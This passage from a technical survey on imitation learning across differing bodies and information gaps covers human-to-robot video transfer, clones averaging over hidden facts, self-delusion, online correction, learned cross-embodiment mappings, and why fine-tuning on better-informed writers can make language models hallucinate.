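Whole systems differ in many ways besides these links, so comparing them does not isolate the links' effect. Each team also ran a narrower test, removing one link and keeping the rest of the system.

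| Method | What the team removed | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-VLA | Prediction of one body's next frame from the other's code | Codes that retrieve their human or robot partner | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| SALA | Language alignment | Success in simulation with varied scenes | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| CLAP | Contrastive loss | Success on real tasks | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| GALA | Hand-shape code | Success in simulation | 50.9% | 55.7% |

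All four links helped, but the tests provide limited evidence about learning from people. SALA's simulation used videos of another robot arm in place of human video, and GALA's test used data from only one robot. HARP-VLA's test compared people with robots, but it measured how well the codes matched, not whether a robot completed a task. Only the CLAP test measured robot success after training on human video, and the difference the link made amounts to a few trials.

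### When different forces look the same

Suppose someone lifts an opaque carton that weighs 0.1 kg when empty and 1.1 kg when full. The two videos may look identical. If a gripper has two flat jaws and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each jaw must press with at least

$$N=\frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

which is about 1 newton for the empty carton and 11 newtons for the full one.

An inverse dynamics model can't determine the grip force from frames that could show either an empty or a full carton. For continuous actions, the model that Torabi and colleagues use predicts a single average. After equal experience with empty and full cartons, it would predict about 6 newtons, which is more than the empty carton needs and too little to hold the full one. A longer clip might help if people lift full cartons more slowly, but an encoder that compares only two frames could miss the difference.

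Latent actions have the same problem. In CLAP, a robot command consists of a position, an orientation and a gripper opening, with no term for force. The gripper squeezes the carton when the commanded opening is narrower than the carton, so the robot recordings contain some indirect information about force. But when the model matches a human clip to a robot code, the squeeze is determined by the robot recordings used to learn that code, regardless of how hard the teacher gripped. GALA's hand shapes don't include force either.

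The learner could not tell the two forces apart from more video of the same kind, because every new clip of a rising carton would fit both. The learner needs a measurement, either from a sensor on the teacher or from its own jaws as the carton begins to slip.

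## When teacher and learner perceive different things

A teacher who packed a carton knows roughly what it weighs, while a robot watching her lift it sees only the cardboard, and a sharper camera would not help. The problem is milder when she sees a cup from above and the robot sees it from the side, because both have the information they need about where the cup is, but in different forms.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition that separates these cases. Write $f_L(s)$ for what the learner observes in state $s$, and $\pi_T(s)$ for the probabilities with which the teacher chooses each action there. Exact copying is impossible if there are two states $s$ and $s'$ for which

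$$f_L(s)=f_L(s')\quad\text{but}\quad \pi_T(s)\neq\pi_T(s').$$

A learner cannot fully imitate its teacher if two states look the same to the learner but the teacher acts differently in them, because the learner has to behave the same way in both. If no such pair of states exists, then a mapping from the learner's observations to the teacher's actions exists, and the remaining problem is to find it.

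### Making human video look like robot video

A policy trained on video of human hands receives images of a robot's hands when it runs. One solution is to edit the images, and Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier systems that do this in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*. EgoMimic masks out the human arm, while Masquerade replaces it with a computer-generated robot in a matching pose. Both must also edit the robot's live camera images in the same way, so that the policy receives similar images in training and in use.

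Another solution is to build a three-dimensional model of the scene and compute what the robot's camera would see, as Hand2Robot does with its scans. This can change the viewpoint as well as the hand, but someone has to scan or model everything that matters. Other systems leave the images unchanged and learn features that stay the same across viewpoints.

Lee, Jang and colleagues' own system, RoboTryOn, borrows from software that shows shoppers how clothes would look on them. It keeps the movement and replaces the person:

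1. Software masks the human arm and hand. It enlarges the mask so that the outline doesn't reveal what was there, and draws a simple hand skeleton over the gap.
2. An image model fills the gap with the robot in a few selected frames.
3. A video model generates the frames in between, following the skeleton.
4. An inverse dynamics model infers joint commands from the generated robot video.

The image and video models learned only from robot recordings, by restoring robot arms that the software had masked. They need no paired data, because a masked frame with a skeleton looks much the same whether the mask covers a human or a robot arm. The inverse dynamics model never has to process images of human hands, on which such models normally fail.

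The team measured the visual gap and the action gap separately. For the visual gap, they ran video frames through the image encoder of the vision-language-action model π0.5 and computed how far the resulting features were from those of real robot video. The distance was 125.5 for unedited human video. Masking the arm hardly changed it, overlaying a robot roughly halved it, and RoboTryOn reduced it to 32.7.

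The action gap was tested by replaying RoboTryOn's inferred commands in simulated copies of 66 recorded scenes, with no camera feedback. These commands completed the task in 69.7% of cases, compared with 34.8% for commands retargeted from the tracked human hand. The retargeted commands usually brought the robot's hand near the object but failed to grasp it securely.

The team then trained π0.5 on teleoperated demonstrations of four simple tasks, with or without converted human video of those tasks and seven new ones. Adding RoboTryOn's video raised average success on the new tasks from 2.1% to 60.0% across two robots. Average success stayed below 10% with EgoMimic's or Masquerade's method. Both methods used retargeted commands and edited the live images to match the training images. These low rates suggest that bad action labels were a bigger obstacle than differences in appearance, although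 the comparison doesn't isolate the two.

For RoboTryOn, Lee, Jang and colleagues filmed the human videos from the position of the robot's head camera, so the system did not have to handle a difference in viewpoint. They caution that a moving camera would fall outside what their models learned. The system still depends on tracking the human hand. When they stopped using the tracked wrist position to correct the commands, success on the new tasks fell from 73.0% to 48.0% on one of the robots.

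### Why a clone averages over hidden facts

Editing the images cannot add information they never contained. Suppose a corridor ends in two identical doors, one of which is unlocked at random each time. The teacher knows which one it is and walks straight to it. The learner sees the same two doors every time, but the teacher goes left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half.

If the clone goes left with probability $q$, its average training loss is

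$$-\tfrac12\ln q-\tfrac12\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. A perfectly trained clone that observes $o$ follows the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that would look like $o$:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(s)\mid f_L(s)=o\big].$$

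More demonstrations or a larger network would not change this, because the average is what successful training produces.

A clone without memory picks a door at random on every try, so it needs two tries on average, and one time in 32 it still hasn't found the unlocked door after five. A learner that remembers which door failed needs $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot2=1.5$ tries on average and never more than two. The teacher, who knows which door is unlocked, needs one. Half of the clone's extra tries therefore come from not knowing which door is unlocked, and the other half from retrying the door that already failed.

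The learner's performance can suffer much more when it has to search. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, while the learner starts in the middle and sees only one square away. If each end is 20 squares from the middle, the teacher needs 20 steps. A sensible learner walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 39 steps on average. The clone steps left or right at random until an end comes into view, which takes 381 steps on average. The teacher never searches, so the demonstrations contain no searching to copy.

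A learner can sometimes imitate a teacher who perceives something the learner doesn't, such as a driver who hears car horns that are absent from the learner's training video. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses a diagram of which variables influence which to determine whether the learner can still imitate properly over a sequence of actions.

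### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A network that receives the whole history of actions and results could remember which door failed. But cloning with memory can make the problem worse. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The same reasoning applies to the doors.

A sequence model trained on the demonstrations learns that when the teacher goes left, the left door is unlocked. This inference is correct when the model is predicting the teacher. But suppose the model controls the robot and picks the left door at random. If it treats this action like one of the teacher's, it will infer, without evidence, that the left door is unlocked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

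Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The correct inference depends only on how likely each possible fact was beforehand and how well it explains the result:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(o\mid a,\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action is an *intervention*, one the model chose without access to $\theta$. A model that treats its own action as the teacher's also multiplies by $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the teacher would have acted that way. This is a mistake because only the action's result, not the action itself, carries information about the doors.

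Suppose the teacher pushes the unlocked door 90% of the time and the locked one by mistake otherwise. The unlocked door sticks and opens on only half of pushes. If the learner pushes the left door and it stays shut, the odds that it is unlocked should halve. A model that treats the learner's push as the teacher's also multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1=9$, so they rise by a factor of 4.5 instead.

| Failed pushes on the left door | Correct probability that it is unlocked | Probability if the pushes count as the teacher's |
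|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 82% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 11% | 99% |

Each failure makes the model more confident in the wrong door. A less reliable teacher would do less harm. If only 60% of her pushes were on the unlocked door, each failure would multiply the odds by $1.5\times0.5=0.75$, and the model would gradually come to favor the other door.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot-machine arms, one of which paid out more often than the rest. They show three 20-round runs for each kind of inference. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms at first and mostly chose the best one by the end of every run.

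Recorded demonstrations are not enough to train a network to make the correct inference. If the learner goes left but the recorded teacher went right, the recording can't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the teacher went left doesn't help, because the left door was unlocked in that one. Even unlimited recordings would not solve this problem, though it matters less when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

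### Correcting the learner as it acts

Ortega and colleagues propose that the learner choose its own actions while an informed teacher labels each step with the action she would have taken. If the learner tries the left door and finds it locked, the teacher's label is "right door", so the training data include what to do after a failure. The older method DAgger collects labels in the same way, but it was designed to prepare learners for states that demonstrations don't cover.

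Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, analysed when this works. If the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact from its history and can recover from early mistakes, then, under some further assumptions, methods that train on the learner's own behaviour come to match the teacher's average performance over a long enough episode. Methods that train only on recordings have no such guarantee. Some methods that train on the learner's own behaviour compare it with recordings, so they need practice in the environment but don't need a teacher to be available during it.

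In a five-armed bandit test, the online learner matched the teacher in every setting where the feedback gave any information about the best arm. The offline learner matched the teacher in only some settings, though in more of them when the teacher made more mistakes. In one setting where it failed, it picked an arm at random and was still repeating that choice after 2,000 steps.

The team also trained a simulated runner. The teacher knew the target speed, but the learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the learner its last five steps of history should have helped it find the right speed. The history made performance worse with behaviour cloning, but with DAgger it eventually brought the learner's actions closer to the teacher's.

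Online correction is tiring for a human teacher, who must respond to many situations she did not create. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training on recordings first and correcting the learner online afterwards. Learning the structure of a task takes most of the data, and removing the delusion takes comparatively little. A robot reaching into clutter often blocks its own view, so *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) combines a memory of past observations with teacher labels for the learner's own states.

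An informed teacher's corrections still don't teach the learner to look for useful information that the teacher already has. If a notice at the far end of the corridor showed which door was unlocked, she would never tell the learner to go and read it, because she already knows what it says.

### Switching between imitation and exploration

Learners can discover such behaviour by reinforcement learning, if they have a reward to learn from. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, uses imitation where the teacher's actions are reproducible and reward elsewhere. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures how far this policy is from the teacher's in each state, a distance $d(s)$. The loss in that state is

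$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}},\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight shifts from imitation to reward as the distance grows. In front of the two doors, the auxiliary policy would be split evenly while the teacher was certain, so the reward would count for more.

Weihs and colleagues tested this on a harsher version of the problem, with four doors. One door opens only with a code, which never changes, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. She always opens the best door. A learner that clones her can't tell which door that is, so it picks among those three at random and averages −0.67. It would do better to use the door with the code, but the teacher never does.

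ADVISOR scored 1, the most a learner without the teacher's knowledge can expect. Pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and no standard combination of the two scored above −0.17. The researchers had designed this task to expose the problem, but results on standard navigation tasks were more mixed. ADVISOR reached a specified point in 88.2% of trials, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone. When the task was to find an object, ADVISOR learned faster, but its final success rate was 29.9%, slightly below the 31.6% for reinforcement learning alone.

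### Limiting what the teacher knows

If the teacher is a program, its designer can also stop it from using information the learner lacks. Mammadov and colleagues train two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the learner's, to produce the same code for the same moment. The teacher's policy receives only this code, and the learner later runs the same policy with its own encoder.

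In a task called Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach one corner, which only the teacher can identify. In another, called TunnelVision, the learner sees only the three squares ahead of it and has to turn to look for obstacles, while the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and doesn't need to turn.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% |
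| DAgger | 38% | 15% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% |

When the learners received the teacher's observations, every imitation method matched the teacher or came close, so the missing information explains the failures. On Corners, the learners observed only their position and last action, so they couldn't tell which corners they had tried. DAgger's low score there therefore doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues. The last row shows that the two small tasks didn't require a teacher. RAIL outperformed plain reinforcement learning in two tasks with richer observations, succeeding 98% of the time against 78% in one of them.

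To check that the code had lost the hidden fact, the team trained a network to guess the target corner from the code. It was right 25.4% of the time, about chance. When they let the reward influence the encoders, information about the corner got back into the code, and the learner's success rate fell to 28%.

Researchers cannot retrain a human teacher in this way, but they can hide information from one. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people steer a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. For some demonstrations, software masked the shape of the hole on the operator's screen, so the operator had to search for the right angle. The recordings kept the unmasked images, and the team used them to train a policy with memory.

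After training on a square and a star, the policy cloned from sighted operators inserted two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse, in 20% and 17% of attempts, while the policy cloned from the blindfolded operators inserted them in 100% and 96%. The learner could see everything but had little experience of how a new shape should line up, so copying the blindfolded operators' searching helped it more than copying the sighted operators' precise movements.

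The blindfold made demonstrations longer, more than doubling the average number of steps for some shapes. To check whether longer recordings alone explained the benefit, the team gave the ordinary clone in a maze game enough extra demonstrations to equalise the number of steps, but it still did poorly on new mazes. The blindfold also has to suit the task. When the team covered the peg operators' images with heavy noise instead of a mask, only 58% of demonstrations succeeded, and the policy got worse at the shapes it had trained on.

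Route-planning programs can be treated similarly. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two planners as teachers for a robot learning to find objects, one fully informed and one that has to search room by room.

### Language models that copy better-informed writers

Developers usually train a language model first to predict a large amount of text and then to reproduce example answers, many of them written by people. This second stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, is behaviour cloning with words as the actions. When asked to name the founder of a small museum, a writer may know the answer or look it up. If the model has not learned that fact, the right name is as arbitrary to it as the unlocked door. From many such examples, it may learn to give a plausible name in a confident tone.

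As in the example of the door with the code, the learner's best choice is one the teacher rarely demonstrates: a model that lacks a fact should honestly say "I don't know", but a well-informed writer rarely does. By 2023, John Schulman, Yoav Goldberg and others had suggested that fine-tuning could therefore teach models to *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. This pattern fits the averaging argument well. Changing those training answers, for example to "I don't know", changed how the model responded when it lacked the facts.

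In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer when asked many times before fine-tuning. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it had learned.

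The damage depended on how long training lasted. When training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. With a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, the model at that point correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, but after 50 passes through the set it answered only 55.8% correctly. Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave better overall results than training only on facts it already knew perfectly.

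The averaging argument does not quite predict these losses. It explains why a model would invent an answer to an unfamiliar question, but Gekhman and colleagues measured errors on facts the model had known. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduces the effect and treats it as forgetting, in which learning new facts disrupts old ones. New facts in the training answers could cause forgetting even if the writer knew nothing about other subjects that the model didn't already know.

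*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) raises another objection. In its experiments, models began making overconfident errors as soon as they learned facts about the individuals in their training data, so fine-tuning on human answers can't be the only cause. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because the people who write ordinary training text also know things that a model can't infer from the preceding words.

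A model's own guesses can add to the problem during a conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but it later brings them up again. If the model treats its earlier sentence as coming from an informed speaker, the guess becomes evidence for itself, just as pushing the left door did.

One remedy is to rewrite training answers so that they stay within the model's knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that this reduced hallucinations in two small models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, with no clear loss of general ability. In the same tests, an existing method that trains a model on text it generated itself did not improve accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting requires testing the model's knowledge of each claim, and the current procedure is too resource-intensive for large training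 sets.

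## Learning the mapping from data

Most retargeting software needs a person to list which parts of the human body correspond to which parts of the robot. A learner can instead estimate the mapping from examples. The most direct way uses *paired data*, in which every teacher state is matched with the corresponding learner state. Such pairs are hard to collect when the teacher is a person and the learner is a robot, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer pairs or none.

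### How people acquire their pairs

People also need a mapping to copy one another, and psychologists disagree about where it comes from. The face is the hardest case. A baby can learn what her hand movements look like by watching them, but she can't see her own tongue. To copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, she has to match a movement she sees to one she can only feel.

In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants aged 12 to 21 days copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers. They later reported that newborns, the youngest 42 minutes old, also copied facial movements. They proposed that infants innately represent seen and felt movements in a common form, and can therefore compare the two without practice.

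Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn by association to match movements they see with movements they make. If someone often sees a movement while making it, a link forms between the sight and the action. People get this experience from watching their own hands, looking in mirrors and moving together with others. Adults also imitate babies a lot. When a baby smiles and sees her father smile back, she can link the sight of a smile to the act of smiling, even though she cannot see her own face.

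Newborns have had almost no chance to form these links, so if they do copy faces, Heyes's account is at best incomplete, but the evidence that they do is disputed. Susan Jones found that young infants also stick out their tongues at flashing lights, so the gesture may just express interest. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues published a more thorough test of 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, showing them nine actions by a person and two movements of objects. The infants were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else. Meltzoff and colleagues replied that the procedure was flawed and that the data did show infants copying tongue movements.

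A 2021 meta-analysis of 336 effect sizes, by a team that included Oostenbroek, found a positive average effect. But the effect varied between research groups, and none of 13 differences in method explained the variation. Either some groups use a procedure that brings out a real ability, or their choices in running and analysing the studies produced the effect.

In 2007, Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested whether training can change the matches that adults already have. When people watch an index finger move, the muscle that moves their own index finger becomes easier to activate, and the same is true of the little finger. Researchers can measure this effect by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the twitch. The team trained people to move their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. After this *counter-mirror training*, watching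 a little finger move primed the index finger muscle more than watching an index finger move did.

The experiment is good evidence that adults can learn a mapping from pairs, even one that contradicts the obvious resemblance. It is weaker evidence about infants, because they might start with innate matches that later experience can overwrite.

### Pairs rendered in simulation

A computer can draw pairs that would be tedious to record. *UniLatent* (2026) presents a method for reusing one robot's demonstrations on another robot. In simulation, both robots move their grippers to the same position and orientation in the same scene, and the software renders an image of each. About 100,000 such pairs train an image encoder. If $o_T$ is the image of the teacher robot and $o_L$ the matching image of the learner robot, training minimises

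$$\lVert E_T(o_T)-E_L(o_L)\rVert^2.$$

The learner's encoder $E_L$ is an existing network that stays fixed, and training updates only the teacher's encoder $E_T$. After training, $E_T$ maps an image of the teacher robot to nearly the same features that $E_L$ gives for an image of the learner robot in the same pose. A policy trained on the teacher's encoded demonstrations can then run on the learner's encoded camera images.

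The team trained policies on simulated demonstrations by one robot arm and tested them on two others, in three tasks. With no demonstrations from the new arms, the policies succeeded in 76.0% of trials on average. A version trained on pictures of the new arm, reconstructed from the aligned features, succeeded in 44.5%. A version that used the same fixed encoder for both robots, without alignment, succeeded in about 12% on average. Features from general image training were therefore not enough for reliable transfer, even between arms that look broadly alike to a person.

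On real arms, the team also used ten demonstrations from the new robot for each task. The policy then succeeded in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 for a policy trained on those ten demonstrations alone.

Pairs determine a mapping only in the situations they cover, so the choice of pairs affected the results. When the simulated grippers' poses were drawn from all reachable poses rather than mostly from those that occur in manipulation, success at closing a box fell from 93% to 60% on one arm and from 81% to 32% on the other.

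*UniLatent* also relies on a definition of a pair that its designers chose rather than learned from data. Two robots correspond when the midpoints between their fingertips have the same position and orientation. This is sensible for arms with two-jaw grippers that take the same kind of command, the only robots it tested. With a human teacher, someone would first have to choose a gripper pose for each hand posture, which is the problem retargeting tries to solve.

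### Matching by time and by progress

Time can provide pairs without anyone labelling them. In 2018, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues published *time-contrastive networks*, which learn from several cameras filming the same event. Take a frame $a$ from one camera, the frame $p$ that another camera recorded at the same moment, and a frame $n$ that the first camera recorded a little later. The network $\phi$ learns to satisfy

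$$\lVert \phi(a)-\phi(p)\rVert^2+m<\lVert \phi(a)-\phi(n)\rVert^2,$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. Frames $a$ and $n$ share a background and a viewpoint, so the network can separate them only by what has changed in between, such as the tilt of a cup.

This works well for different viewpoints, but matching two bodies by timestamp requires them to move in sync. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, point out that synchronized recordings may not exist, since a child imitating a running adult cannot keep up. Hudson, Warnell and colleagues (2021), in *Skeletal Feature Compensation for Imitation Learning with Embodiment Mismatch*, add that time-based rewards had proved hard to use for periodic movements such as walking.

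Another option is to match frames by how far the task has progressed, as *temporal cycle-consistency* (2019) does. Starting from frame $i$ of one video, it finds the most similar moment in a second video, then the moment in the first video most similar to that. If this leads back to frame $\hat\imath$, the loss is $(i-\hat\imath)^2$, so starting at frame 40 and returning to frame 43 gives a loss of 9. The return is accurate when the features used to compare frames describe the state of the task rather than the room.

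XIRL, published by Kevin Zakka and colleagues in 2021, turned such features into a reward. It trained the network on videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task and averaged the features of the final frames to get a goal $g$. The reward for an observation $o$ was

$$r(o)=-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\lVert\phi(o)-g\rVert^2,$$

with $\kappa$ as a scaling constant. A learner with a new body could then practise by reinforcement learning. It never had to know which of its movements corresponded to the demonstrator's, only whether it was getting closer to the end.

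Liu and Song (2026), in *BATCH*, use progress to pair human and robot recordings frame by frame. Their people wore camera glasses, and a similar pair of glasses sat on the robot. In one task, an object goes into a container and out again six or seven times per recording, so a frame can have several good matches. Averaging them could produce a blend that matches none. The system therefore keeps up to $K$ candidate matches for each frame and minimises

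$$\ell_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{ik}\big[(i-\hat\mu_{ik})^2+\lambda\log\hat\sigma_{ik}\big].$$

Here $\pi_{ik}$ is the weight of candidate $k$, $\hat\mu_{ik}$ is the frame where its return trip ends on average, $\hat\sigma_{ik}$ is the uncertainty about that frame, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The network also estimates whether a frame has any counterpart, so irrelevant actions, such as pausing to scratch one's nose, need not disrupt the alignment.

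After training, *dynamic time warping* finds the stretch of human video that best fits each stretch of robot video. It keeps the frames in order but lets one human frame match several robot frames. This helps because people were about twice as fast as the robot at the container task and 3.4 times as fast at putting a cup on a saucer.

The table gives the percentage of matched frames that belonged to the same phase of the task, according to human labels. Some of the human videos came from the robot's setting and others from new scenes.

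| Basis for matching | Container, same setting | Container, new scenes | Cup, same setting | Cup, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features with warping | 69.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| Learned features without warping | 61.8 | 24.7 | 61.9 | 70.8 |
| Learned features and hand poses, with warping | 43.7 | 54.6 | 79.2 | 76.5 |
| General image features with warping | 39.4 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 22.1 |
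| Fraction of the recording elapsed | 34.9 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |

Adding hand positions and orientations improved performance with the cup but reduced it with the container. Liu and Song suggest that these measurements are useful only when people and robots move through similar positions.

Even with learned features and warping, 42% of matched frames were in the wrong phase in the container task's new scenes, and 28% in the cup task's. The pairs still improved the policies. In half of the fine-tuning steps, the model predicted the robot's video from the matching human clip. In settings that only the human videos had covered, the resulting policies scored on average 45% higher than policies trained on both kinds of data without this prediction step, and 138% higher than policies trained only on robot data. These relative gains come from 20 one-minute runs of the container task and 30 attempts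 at the cup task per method. Pairing clips at random lowered performance on both tasks, which suggests that the correspondence itself helped, not just the extra video.

The approach assumes that people and robots go through the same steps in roughly the same order. If a person steadies the saucer first and the robot picks up the cup first, no warping that preserves order can match both steps.

### Mappings without pairs

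Older work tried to do without pairs altogether, mostly in small simulations. In 2017, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, looked for features from which a classifier cannot tell teacher from learner. A network $F$ extracts features from an image $o$. One classifier, $C$, uses them to judge whether the behaviour is expert, while another, $D$, tries to tell whose environment the image came from. The objective is

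$$\min_{F,C}\;\max_{D}\;L_{\text{skill}}(C,F)-\lambda L_{\text{source}}(D,F),$$

where each $L$ is a classification error and $\lambda$ balances the two. $D$ tries to make its own error small, and $F$ tries to make the same error large, so $F$ discards whatever reveals the source. The learner then practises, with $C$'s estimate that it looks like an expert as the reward.

The teacher also has to provide some bad attempts. Otherwise, all the good behaviour would come from the teacher and all the poor behaviour from the learner, making it impossible to separate differences in skill from differences between teacher and learner.

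The method learned to move a point and a two-jointed arm to a target when the cameras were about 40 degrees apart. In a pendulum task, changing the camera angle left too little information in the features, so the team changed only the pendulum's colour. Kim and colleagues later found that the method worked with a 30-degree change of view in a reaching task but failed with a 180-degree change in a task where the arm had to trace letters.

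Hudson and colleagues object that $D$ classifies single images, so the method works only if those images differ because of the body or the camera, and never because of the quality of the behaviour. For example, a humanoid about to fall looks wrong in a single frame, so features that hide the source of the image may also hide the fall.

Their own method translates the learner's measurements, such as joint angles and head height, before comparing them with the teacher's. For a list of measurements $z$, the translation is $Az+b$, where $A$ is diagonal, so it can only stretch and shift each measurement separately. They kept it this simple because a more flexible translation could turn a stumble into a perfect stride, and the learner would get the highest score without improving. With the restriction, three simulated humanoids learned to walk from a motion-capture recording of a person. However,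 someone has to choose measurements that both bodies share.

Kim and colleagues learned mappings for actions as well as states. They assume that the teacher and the learner have each demonstrated the same few tasks, though not at the same speed or from the same starting points. One network, $f$, translates the learner's state into a teacher state. The teacher's policy $\pi_T$ picks an action there, and a second network, $g$, translates it back into a learner action. Training looks for

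$$\min_{f,g}\;-J(g\circ\pi_T\circ f)+\lambda\,d(\sigma_{L\to T},\sigma_T).$$

The first term rewards good performance $J$ by the combined policy, which in practice meant agreement with the learner's own demonstrations. In the second term, $\sigma_T$ is the distribution of the teacher's transitions from one state to the next, $\sigma_{L\to T}$ is the distribution of the learner's translated transitions, and $d$ is the distance between them. On a pair of simulated pendulums with a known correct mapping, the method's average error was 0.057, compared with 0.72 for the best competing method.

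Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, needed no demonstrations to find the mapping. Both agents move at random and record their actions. If $G$ translates learner states $x$, $H$ translates learner actions $a$, and $M$ predicts the teacher's next state, the loss is

$$\big\lVert G(x_{t+1})-M\big(G(x_t),H(x_t,a_t)\big)\big\rVert_1.$$

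The condition on $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ requires that acting and then translating give the same result as translating and then acting, so networks can be trained to minimise the difference between the two results. Checking only that each state returns to itself when mapped from learner to teacher and back would be a weaker test, because a mapping could pair every learner state with the teacher state one step too late and still pass. The team had to train $M$ first and freeze it, because networks trained together could have reached a perfect score by mapping everything to zero.

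In one test, the teacher's policy took a simulated arm's internal state as input, while the learner had only camera images of the same arm. With the mapping, the policy reached its target in 92% of trials, compared with 0% for a mapping trained on round trips without the dynamics. The teacher and learner shared a body and its commands, which made the problem easier. A running policy transferred from a two-legged simulated cheetah to a three-legged one scored 2,471, compared with 6,270 on its original body.

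*Gromov-Wasserstein matching* never compares a teacher state with a learner state directly. It compares distances within each domain. If two moments in the demonstration are far apart, the two matching moments in the learner's behaviour should be equally far apart. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, minimise

$$\min_{u}\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|d_T(y,y')-d_L(x,x')\big|^2\,u_{x,y}\,u_{x',y'}.$$

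Each $y$ is a state-action pair of the teacher, and each $x$ is a state-action pair of the learner. The functions $d_T$ and $d_L$ measure distances between the teacher's pairs and between the learner's pairs, respectively. The weight $u_{x,y}$ sets how much of $x$ is matched with $y$. As the learner practises, it receives a higher reward the closer the distances between its pairs are to those between the matching teacher pairs.

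This works even when the demonstrator and the learner have different numbers of measurements. An agent controlling a pole on a cart, which has five measurements, learned to swing the pole upright from a single demonstration by a pendulum, which has three.

The methods trade one kind of data for another:

| Basis of the mapping | From the teacher | From the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered pairs | Simulated images in chosen poses | Simulated images in the same poses |
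| Task progress | Videos of the task | Videos of the same task |
| Shared tasks | Demonstrations of several tasks, with actions | Demonstrations of the same tasks, with actions |
| Features that hide the source | Good and bad attempts on video | Practice |
| Dynamics | Random movement, with actions | Random movement, with actions |
| Distances | One demonstration, with actions | Practice |

Several rows of the table require data that is hard to get from a human teacher, since nobody records the commands a brain sends to the muscles and few people would agree to move at random for hours. The experiments behind the last four rows used only simulated agents or robots.

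### Symmetry and the single pair

Methods that learn without paired examples also have a limit that more data cannot remove. Suppose a teacher and a robot each have a corridor of five squares, numbered from −2 at the left end to 2 at the right. Each can step left (−1) or right (+1), and the two ends look the same. The teacher walks from the middle to square 2, which has a power socket. The robot's socket is also on square 2, but nothing in the robot's data shows this.

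One possible mapping is direct, with $G(x)=x$ for squares and $H(a)=a$ for steps. Another is a mirror image, with $G(x)=-x$ and $H(a)=-a$. The mirror mapping passes the dynamics test perfectly:

$$G(x+a)=-(x+a)=-x-a=G(x)+H(a).$$

The mirror mapping also preserves every distance, since squares 1 and 2 are as far apart as −1 and −2. Mapping a square across and back returns the starting square. A robot that wanders at random from the middle spends as much time on the left as on the right, so a classifier could not distinguish mirrored data from direct data. The two mappings have exactly the same loss, but the direct mapping takes the robot to its socket and the mirror mapping takes it to a blank wall.

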